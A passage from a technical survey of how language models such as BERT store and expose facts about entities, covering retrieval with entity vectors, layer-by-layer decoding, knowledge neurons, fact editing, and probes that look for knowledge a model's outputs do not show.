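KPR's main test was EntityQuestions, whose questions each concern one entity, often an obscure one. Its top 20 passages contained the answer for 69.4% of the questions, compared with 56.8% for the same program without the entity layer. The gain was only about one point on two general question sets. KPR helped most with rare entities, which were the weak point of Entities as Experts. Plain keyword search still did slightly better on EntityQuestions (71.2%), but much worse on one of the general sets (59.1% against KPR's 80.7%). Adding the entity layer to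 a stronger modern search model raised the score from 71.0% to 76.8%.

KPR's layer sits on top of BERT, like Broscheit's classifier, but it adds entity information to the vector used for search, so it doesn't have to influence the layers below. KPR scored 69.0%, while inserting the same entity vectors into BERT's input scored 63.8% with the same linking program, possibly because some of the inserted information gets lost on the way through BERT.

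Not all of the improvement comes from knowledge about entities. With random vectors in place of the ones from BERT, KPR still scored 64.9%, keeping about two-thirds of the gain. A random vector holds no facts, but it can help match a question to a passage that mentions the same entity, because both get the same vector. Vectors from Wikipedia2Vec reached 65.9%, and those from BERT's last layer 69.3%. The last few points of the gain are therefore the better measure of what BERT's hidden states add about an entity. They suggest that BERT's hidden states for a few passages contain useful information about an entity even when its name is missing.

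Like ERNIE, *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025) uses entity vectors trained with TransE on a knowledge base. It stores them in a lookup table and uses them to help a large language model answer questions.

Other recent work keeps a large lookup memory but doesn't tie its entries to entities. Engram, introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), looks up stored vectors by the exact sequence of a few neighbouring tokens, which takes little compute and needs no entity labels. *MoME* (2026) notes that most such memories depend on a token or a short sequence of tokens, not on the wider context. A memory that looks up "Thor" by its spelling alone will return the same entry for the film and the god, so the rest of the network has to tell them apart. MoME lets the context influence which entry the model retrieves, using a similar amount of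 compute. This is closer to how Entities as Experts handles an ambiguous name, but MoME has no labels that tie an entry to a particular entity.

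## Where entity information sits: layers, geometry and neurons

BERT's output layer and Broscheit's entity classifier both use the last hidden state. But BERT-base has 12 layers, and some information about an entity may be easier to decode from lower layers, or may have faded by the last one. Some studies only decode what a layer contains. Others change part of the network and measure how its answers change, which gives better evidence of what the model uses, but less evidence than one might expect of where it stores a fact.

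### Decoding facts from every layer

BERT's output layer has learned to decode only the last layer's hidden states, so Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, trained a separate output layer for each of BERT-base's 12 layers. They froze BERT, initialized each new output layer as a copy of the pretrained one, and trained it to predict masked words from the corresponding layer's hidden states, using about two million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then tested all 12 layers on LAMA's questions.

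| LAMA questions | Right in the last layer | Right in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29% | 34% |
| Google-RE | 10% | 15% |
| ConceptNet | 15% | 21% |
| SQuAD | 13% | 20% |

About a sixth of the T-REx facts that some layer gets right are missing from the last layer, and about a third in the other sets. For example, the tenth layer correctly completes "Rocky Balboa was born in ____" with "Philadelphia", which the last layer ranks only 26th. (The formula in *BERTnesia* takes the best single layer, but the text describes counting every layer's right answers. The count fits the numbers better, because average accuracy rose towards the last layer.)

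The any-layer score is generous because some of BERT's 12 attempts at each question will be right by luck, and Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often. The new output layers have 24 million weights each, but they probably didn't supply many of the facts themselves, because all 12 learned from the same text and those on the early layers recalled little.

Accuracy rose slowly through the first eight layers and then much faster. Scores for about 15% of the T-REx relations roughly doubled in the last layer alone. BERT could answer questions about official languages only in the last two layers, and it never learned which countries have diplomatic relations. For three of the 41 relations, an earlier layer did better than the last one.

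This late rise does not mean that the top layers store the facts. Wallat and colleagues decoded the hidden state at the blank, where the answer must end up regardless of which part of the network supplies it. The same rise would appear if lower layers retrieved information about the subject and upper layers turned it into a word.

### What fine-tuning erases

Wallat and colleagues repeated the procedure on versions of BERT-base they had fine-tuned for other purposes, training new output layers each time. The table gives scores on T-REx. The last column is the share of relations on which an earlier layer beat the final layer.

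| Fine-tuning | Last layer | Any layer | Relations better in an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 34% | 7% |
| Ranking web passages for search queries | 23% | 29% | 2% |
| Masked words in SQuAD's articles | 15% | 23% | 12% |
| Masked words in the web passages | 14% | 21% | 10% |
| Answering questions, SQuAD 2 | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| Answering questions, SQuAD 1 | 6% | 15% | 43% |

Up to the sixth layer, the fine-tuned models plotted alongside BERT performed about as well as the original. They did worse in higher layers, and because each version had its own newly trained output layers, the losses can't be due only to a mismatch with the original output layer. Some of the facts may remain in a form that such an output layer can't decode.

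BERT lost half its T-REx score even when it was only trained further to fill in masked words in new text. The loss was much the same with 8.8 million web passages as with about 500 Wikipedia articles. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the ranking model retained the most factual knowledge because judging whether a passage answers a query takes relational knowledge. That may be right, but the training settings also differed. The ranking model was trained in batches of 128 examples and the others in batches of 8 or 12, and smaller batches make updates noisier.

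Training BERT's weights to name entities could make it easier to recover an entity's identity from the model's representations but harder to recover facts about that entity. A gain in entity linking would not show whether those facts had become harder to recover.

### Do mentions of one entity cluster together?

As well as training a probe, Sakata and colleagues measured whether the hidden states for mentions of the same entity lie near each other and away from those of other entities. They average the hidden states of each entity's mentions to get its centre, then assign every mention to the nearest centre. This gives each entity $e$ a cluster, which they compare with its class, the mentions that really refer to it:

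$$\text{purity}(e) = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(\hat{e})|}{|\text{Cluster}(e)|}, \qquad \text{inverse purity}(e) = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(e)|}{|\text{Class}(e)|}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the entity with the most mentions in the cluster, normally $e$ itself. Purity is low when the cluster contains many mentions of other entities, and inverse purity is low when many of the entity's own mentions are in other clusters.

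In an invented example, six of ten mentions of "Thor" refer to the film and four to the god. One mention of the god lies closer to the film's centre than to the god's, perhaps because the sentence discusses how films portray Norse myths.

| Entity | Mentions | Its cluster | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor (film) | 6 | 6 film, 1 god | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.92 |
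| Thor (god) | 4 | 3 god | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |

F1 combines the two measures as it does precision and recall, because either one alone can be misleading. If every mention fell into the film's cluster, the film would have perfect inverse purity even though the model had separated nothing.

Sakata and colleagues applied this to about 160,000 sentences that mention nearly 8,000 Wikipedia entities. They grouped the cases by difficulty, averaged F1 within each group, and took the area under the resulting curve, where 1 is perfect. At their best layers, the five models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that fit several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that go by several names. Vectors that ignore context did much worse on both. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the first groups the data by name and the second by entity. Scores fell sharply for entities with very dissimilar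 names. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored an F1 of 0.5 on the basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés.

Scores depended heavily on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input (layer 0) to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32, and for varied names from 0.3 to 0.81. Scores for varied names then declined in later layers, possibly because the model's processing shifts toward predicting the next word. Across the models, separation peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers, although GPT-2's best layer was the sixth of 12.

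The method depends on labels more than it appears to. With thousands of dimensions, even random vectors score almost perfectly, partly because each mention contributes to its own entity's centre and so lies closer to it. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, in this case the entities. A high score shows that the entities separate along some set of 20 directions, but not that those directions are the main pattern in the hidden states.

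The reduction can't have created all of the separation, because layer 0 of the same model went through the same reduction and scored 0.38. But Sakata and colleagues had no control with random weights, and even a random network would separate some mentions by mixing neighbouring words into their vectors. The rise by layer 8 is good evidence that the models use context to separate entities, but weaker evidence that they have stored anything about those entities.

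Better separation seems to be weakly associated with better answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B where an organisation has its headquarters or when it was founded, using the organisation's different names. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time for 20 organisations with similar names and 39% of the time for 20 with dissimilar names. They also inserted a mention's hidden state into a question asking Llama 2 13B which of two entities it referred to. The model was right up to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but its accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with how well the entity's mentions clustered.

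Sakata and colleagues tested five models that, unlike BERT, all process text from left to right. They therefore had to input each sentence twice and use the second mention, when the model had already processed the whole sentence. BERT uses the text on both sides of a name without this repetition. If BERT also separates entities best well below its top layer, a classifier on the last layer underestimates the entity information BERT makes available. Wallat and colleagues' results don't settle whether it does, because they examined the blank rather than the name.

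### Writing out a name from one hidden state

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a single hidden state can represent a name of several tokens. They took the state at the last token of a mention, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it back into the same model as an input vector. The only other input was a vector trained to make the model write out the name. This trained vector has at most a few thousand parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in Broscheit's classifier, so it has almost no capacity to memorise names.

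The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news stories exactly, although 87% of those names had more than one token. Middle layers worked best. When the model could also see the original passage, and so copy from it, the best result was 93%.

For comparison, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same text. The best model, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of these, so models don't simply store the preceding tokens in every hidden state. The researchers conclude that language models have special mechanisms for entities.

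The control is somewhat unfair, because the last token of a real name narrows down the earlier tokens more than the end of a random sequence does. The method recovered 33% of the names even from Phi-2's input vectors, where the last token's vector represents only that token. It recovered 64% from the middle layers, and that gain is the better measure of what the network adds. Names that appear often in training text were easier to reproduce, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens, as one would expect if the models stored familiar names as units.

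These results concern names, not the entities they refer to. Producing "New York City" for a mention of "NYC" counts as a failure, while "Thor" would count as a success for both the film and the god. To test relational knowledge, Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's hidden state into that of its country. The decoded result was the exact country 74% of the time, in a test that used only facts the model had already learned.

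Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reproduce but the country harder to find. The last token seems to gather facts about the entity as well as its spelling, and averaging dilutes those facts. This work used only models that generate text from left to right, so it does not establish whether the same is true of BERT.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

None of these studies shows which parts of the network supply a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find them in BERT-base, in the small network that follows self-attention in every layer. This network computes

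$$\text{FFN}(h) = \text{gelu}(h W_1)\, W_2$$

where $h$ is the state that comes out of self-attention and gelu is a function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. $W_1$ turns the 768 numbers in $h$ into 3,072 numbers, called neurons. Each neuron then multiplies its own row of $W_2$, and the network adds up the results. One can think of it as a memory in which each neuron responds to some pattern and retrieves a stored vector. Dai and colleagues hypothesised that BERT keeps facts in this memory and expresses each one through a few neurons.

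They score a neuron $w$ by how much it raises the probability $P$ of the right answer at the blank, as its value goes from 0 up to its normal value $\bar{w}$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

In practice they add up 20 steps instead of computing the integral. The procedure for a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) is as follows:

1. Take several prompts that express the fact in different words, about nine on average, from Elazar and colleagues' ParaRel.
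2. Score the neurons in all 12 layers for each prompt, and keep those with more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that most of the prompts have in common. The threshold starts at 70% of the prompts and moves until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording or grammar of one prompt. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure using each neuron's activation as its score, which selects the most active neurons regardless of their effect on the answer.

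| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when set to 0 | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change when doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Most of the neurons were in the top layers. Setting about four of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons to zero noticeably lowered the probability of the right answer. The percentages are relative, so a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28.

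The suppression result partly follows from the method. The integral equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal value minus its probability with the neuron at 0. Dai and colleagues therefore chose neurons whose removal lowers the probability, then removed them and found that the probability fell. The doubling result is more informative because choosing neurons this way does not guarantee it.

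"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tests which texts activate the neurons, using passages from the Bing search engine. Average activation was 0.485 in passages that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 in passages that contained only the subject, with a random word masked. For the Dublin fact, the most activating passages mention that the city is Ireland's capital, while the least activating ones are about visiting Dublin. This contrast is good evidence that the neurons respond to the relation. The averages are harder to interpret because the masked word was always a specific kind of answer in the first set but could be any word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the masked word should be a city name would show the same difference.

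### Changing BERT's facts by hand

Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. To change an answer from $t$ to $t'$, they subtracted the input vector of $t$ from each knowledge neuron's row of $W_2$ and added eight times the input vector of $t'$. To limit the effect on other facts, they skipped neurons that many facts of the same relation share. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers and never produced the intended one.

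They also erased whole relations by setting the rows of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, perplexity (higher is worse) rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while for other relations it rose only from 120.3 to 121.6. Erasing work locations raised perplexity by 141% for that relation, but also by 10% for the others.

This shows that a few neurons can control an answer, but the update method would work even if those neurons had never stored the old fact. BERT's output layer uses the same word vectors as its input, so adding eight times the vector for "Paris" near the top of the network pushes the output almost directly towards "Paris". The neuron only has to be active on the prompt. Random neurons mostly aren't, which may be why editing them failed. Editing other neurons equally active on the same prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

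### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "that" would be ungrammatical, and looked for the neurons behind the correct choice of determiner. They found one neuron in the tenth layer for "these" and "those", and another in the eleventh for "this" and "that". The search identified the plural neuron for every plural determiner-noun pair and for no singular pair.

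Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. It lowered the probability of "scattered" too, a word that usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

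The grammar neurons were as concentrated as those for facts and lay in the same top layers. This shows that the search finds whatever drives the prediction at the blank. For example, it would identify a neuron that links Italian-sounding names with "Italian" as a knowledge neuron for many people. The factual neurons may still store facts, since a network could keep both kinds of information in the same place.

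Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing the neurons seldom changed BERT's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, BERT preferred the correct word 100% of the time before suppression and 94.8% after. Accuracy can stay almost the same despite a sizeable average drop in probability, because a right answer that falls from a probability of 0.60 to 0.43 is often still the top answer. Niu and colleagues cite another group's tests on two larger models, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

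Their broader objection is that the edits don't behave like changes to knowledge. They tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by adjusting the weights of one layer's small network and nearly always gets the model to give the new answer. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". When they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it kept recommending a dentist for tooth pain.

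Niu and colleagues therefore describe what these networks store as "token expression patterns". The description suits BERT, whose answers to ParaRel's questions often changed with the wording even before any editing. But a failed transfer to "tooth pain" shows only that the edit was narrow. The original model recommended a dentist for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", so its link between teeth and dentists was broader than the one that replaced it.

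### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Dai and colleagues supported their claim about location by editing the neurons they had found, and many other researchers have reasoned the same way. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on GPT-J, an autoregressive model with six billion parameters, using 652 facts that it completes correctly.

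They located each fact by causal tracing, the method that Saynova and colleagues later used to distinguish recall from guesswork, and restored a few neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $o$ the right answer and $v$ the restored values. In one case, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, which fell to 0.001 after the noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, their effect would be about a half.

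Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false answer for every fact at each of nine layers, and measured how close the false answer's probability came to 1. Edits did not work best at the layers with large tracing effects, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains.

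| Known about each edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer it changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. With other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained less of the variation (58.5% on average), but adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 points. The only clear positive relationship appeared in an artificial setting that trained the model to give the right answer even when the subject was noisy, which is very close to what tracing measures.

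Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across a Transformer's layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. An edit at nearly any layer can control the answer, so a successful edit can't confirm that the fact was stored there. The researchers do not reject causal tracing, but they think it answers a different question, about where a model's hidden states carry information as it processes a prompt.

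Their experiments covered only autoregressive models, short English prompts and whole layers, whereas Dai and colleagues worked on single neurons in BERT. The warning still applies to BERT's knowledge neurons, because the rewriting experiment has the same logic. Suppressing or doubling neurons gives better evidence than rewriting them, since neither puts a new answer into the network. These tests show that the neurons contribute to the answer when BERT fills in the blank, but not whether they hold the fact or pass on what lower layers have already retrieved. Passing it on is a real possibility, since most of the neurons sit near the top.

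## Internal probes compared with the model's own answers

A probe may recover a fact from a model's hidden states that the model would also have given if asked well. To show that a model stores more than its output reveals, researchers have to test the probe and the model on the same questions and give the model a fair chance to answer. For BERT, the closest work to such a comparison is Wallat and colleagues' layer-by-layer decoding. The more careful comparisons use newer autoregressive models, and their conclusions depend heavily on which of the model's outputs the probe is compared with.

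### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks the possible answers, because a single generated answer depends too much on the wording and the decoding method. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and compute the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher:

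$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $S$ is a scoring function, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ averages this over different wordings of the question. A stricter version, $K^*$, is 1 only if every pair is in the right order.

An external scoring function uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function reaches a higher average $K$ than every external one, by a statistically significant margin. A scoring function that needs training must not be trained on the fact being tested.

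Gekhman and colleagues used three external functions. The first is the probability of generating the answer after the question, and the second is the same probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), the model is given the question with a proposed answer and replies A for correct or B for incorrect, and the score is the probability of A.

One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, so the model has to work out which B58 the question means. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

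| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

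$K$ depends only on the order of the probabilities, so the probe gets a perfect $K$ even though it gives every answer, including the right ones, a probability below one half.

### What the probe found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 test questions. The questions covered four relations chosen because their answers are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, they took the model's top answer and sampled 1,000 more. The correct answer was missing for 64% of the questions, so they added it from Wikidata. Another language model then marked each answer right or wrong.

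The probe is a linear classifier that predicts whether a candidate answer is correct, using the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and that answer. Its training set had 2,000 other questions on the same four relations, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model already answered all of these questions correctly. If the set had also included questions the model got wrong, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows anything about the subject, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

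The probe's average $K$ was higher than that of every external function for all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, it was 40% higher than the best external function's in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external function throughout, so the models could recognise some answers that they were unlikely to generate.

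For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For some of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Accuracy improved less than one would expect from the gap in $K$. The models' top answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. With the correct answer added to every list of samples, the probe would have reached 32.0%, so most of the possible improvement lies in answers the models almost never generate.

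Some of the probe's advantage may come from features of the answers alone, regardless of the question. In the training data, every right answer matched Wikidata's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test lists also had Wikidata's spelling. The probe could have learned what a Wikidata-style answer looks like, or which record labels are usually right, much as OptiPrompt learned common answers from its training facts. Training the same probe on the answers without the questions would measure how much this contributes.

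### A verdict behind one bad threshold

In a study by Villuri and colleagues, a single number accounts for most of the gap between a probe and the model's own answers. They used 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by one change. The probe scored 0.96, which is the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. When asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

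The model's own output already contained most of this information. The model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and answers YES when the YES score is higher. Villuri and colleagues ranked the conclusions by the difference between the two scores, without any training, and got 0.89. The model failed because every difference was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it answered YES to every conclusion.

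They then fitted a new threshold. The conclusions come from 30 logical structures, and they fitted the threshold on 29 of them and applied it to the last, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median did equally well. So did giving the model four worked examples, which brought the average difference almost exactly to zero and mostly kept the differences in the same order.

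The probe's remaining lead over the output was 0.076 for this model and about 0.01 for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, so Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their method also distinguishes this kind of failure from two others. If a probe succeeds and the output scores are at chance, the model has computed the answer but its output doesn't use it. If both are near chance, there is nothing for a probe to find, as when they asked the smallest model to track an ant through a long series of moves.

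### Judging an answer by its surface

In the yes-or-no task, the visible answer does not reveal whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also had the models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most studies test for hidden knowledge. In that setting, a baseline using ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness as well as probes did when keyword overlap determined correctness (0.870 against 0.856). When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the baseline scored higher than the probes on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818).

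This happens because these small models often fail by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone can spot without looking inside the network. Keyword overlap adds to the problem because it depends on the surface features of the answer, so a probe that tracks those features seems to detect correctness.

The effect should be weaker for short factual answers, because a name has fewer surface features than a sentence. It may not be zero, given how Gekhman and colleagues collected their right and wrong answers.

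### What carries over to facts about entities

In a logic problem, the premises needed to reach a valid conclusion are in the prompt. The question "Who is the author of this book?" doesn't include the author's name. The logic results therefore concern how a model processes a text and don't show how much it has stored.

The threshold explanation doesn't directly apply to *Inside-Out* either. Villuri and colleagues compare different questions against one shared cutoff, and a model can rank the questions well even when the cutoff is in the wrong place. $K$ compares the answers to a single question, and adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change their order. Adjusting a shared threshold therefore couldn't have closed the gap in *Inside-Out*.

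The choice of output score still matters. P(True) relies on the model answering with the letter A or B, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can reverse a model's judgement. With one ordering, the 4-billion-parameter model's score difference ranked conclusions almost perfectly backwards, at 0.03. P(True) can't have been affected that badly, since it was the best external function, but a version that used plain words might have narrowed the gap.

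Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, show how much the answer depends on this choice. They took the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by their position along that direction. Across 12 models and three multiple-choice knowledge tests, this method scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the models' best lettered answers in all 36 comparisons. It beat cloze scoring, which ranks each option by the probability of its text, in 34.

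BERT is closer to the cloze case because it cannot read a list of options and reply with a letter unless trained to do so. A probe that outperforms BERT's blank-filling may therefore show only that blank-filling is a weak way to test what BERT knows.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. The direction beat the output there in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the first direction's accuracy, so most of the advantage came from the text of the answers.

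### Rare entities and training data

The best evidence that probes recover facts about obscure entities should come from models whose training text is public. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on four-option questions about entities that appear exactly once in its pretraining text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, while a classifier on its hidden states answered 75.7% correctly. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.2% and 79.4%.

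The comparison's design favours the classifier, which gives one best answer per question, while the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random from its output distribution. The classifier also did better on questions about events after the training data ended, which the model could not have stored facts about. On one such set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.9% and the classifier 52.9%, a lead nearly as large as on rare entities. The researchers had removed every question that a model could answer without options, which lowers the model's own score. On another set of recent questions, the two were level. Something other than stored facts, perhaps the wording of the options, must be helping the classifier on at least some questions.

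Their headline contrast, 84% against 54%, is even weaker. The 84% is the average probability that a linear probe assigned to correct answers, so a probe that marked every answer as correct would score higher.

A probe may also detect something about the question that any model would pick up. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. The researchers suggest that models mostly agree on which questions they get right, in which case the test can't show whether a probe detects private knowledge or just an easy question.

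Other studies suggest that probes detect correctness only in a limited sense. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, detected errors from the hidden states at the answer's tokens, but their detectors carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that one type of false answer produces hidden states that largely overlap with those of true answers. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Servedio and colleagues (2025) add that many earlier results rest on unrealistic, artificial true and false statements.

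### Finding stored facts without a probe

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only models' behaviour to look for unexpressed knowledge of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it when given the original passage up to the answer, or answer a question placed after that passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions without the passage, two asking for the second entity in the fact and two for the first.

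GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. The popularity of the subject affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts for the most-viewed pages and 94.5% for the least-viewed, while its recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

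Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be facts that a model could recall given the right context. A passage of around 100 words can also make an answer easier to guess, although they tried to exclude guessable facts. The same test would suit BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia's prose. Researchers could mask the answer in its original sentence, keep the paragraph before it, and compare BERT's prediction with the one it gives for a bare prompt such as "X was born in ____".

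### Ranking and choosing in a masked model

BERT gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a correct one-token answer always appears in its ranking, though it may rank too low. A set of 1,000 sampled answers, by contrast, may not include the correct one.

On LAMA, the right answer is among BERT's top ten about twice as often as it is first. At first sight, an answer in tenth place is one that the output layer ranks well but doesn't choose. How well depends on the number of plausible alternatives. If there are $N$ possible answers, one of them correct, and the correct one is at rank $r$, then

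$$K_q = 1 - \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

| Possible answers | Second place | Tenth place |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 (LAMA's whole list) | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |
| 500 (for example, cities) | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 25 (a relation with few answers) | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Ranking the candidates at random scores 0.5 on average. The top row overstates BERT's knowledge because nearly all of LAMA's 21,000 tokens are implausible birthplaces, which is why Gekhman and colleagues count only plausible wrong answers. With 25 candidates, ranking the correct answer tenth is little better than chance. Ranking it second is good evidence of knowledge in every row, unless BERT ranks the same word second for everyone.

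BERT often ranks the same answers highly regardless of the subject. If "London" is near the top for every birthplace, ranking it third for a particular Londoner is not evidence that BERT knows where that person was born. The ranking should be compared with the one BERT produces when the subject's name is hidden. If an answer moves from fortieth place to third when the name appears, the name raised its rank, though possibly only because of how the name looks.

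Adding the same number to every token's score in a masked model leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a threshold can change the model's answer only if it differs between tokens. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* makes this kind of correction by subtracting the prompt's bias toward each token, estimated without the entity's name. This is the closest equivalent in BERT to the fitted threshold of Villuri and colleagues, and it needs no labelled facts.

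Broscheit's entity classifier has a more literal threshold, because it must first decide whether a token refers to any entity. For some of the real mentions that it wrongly labelled "Nil", the right entity may have scored just below Nil. A single adjustment to Nil's score, fitted on the validation stories, could recover these mentions but would also add some false links.

### Thresholds, prompts and new knowledge

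The gains from trained readouts on BERT have different sources, and the earlier controls indicate the most likely source for several of them.

| Change | Result for BERT-base | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the prompt's bias, handwritten prompts on WIKI-UNI | 20.0% to 24.2% | better thresholds |
| OptiPrompt instead of handwritten prompts on LAMA, answers limited to the right type | 37.1% to 49.7%, but 32.4% to 34.1% once the bias is gone | mostly thresholds that suit common answers |
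| Consistency training on three other relations | 27.3% to 33.2% of facts right under every wording | better handling of prompts |
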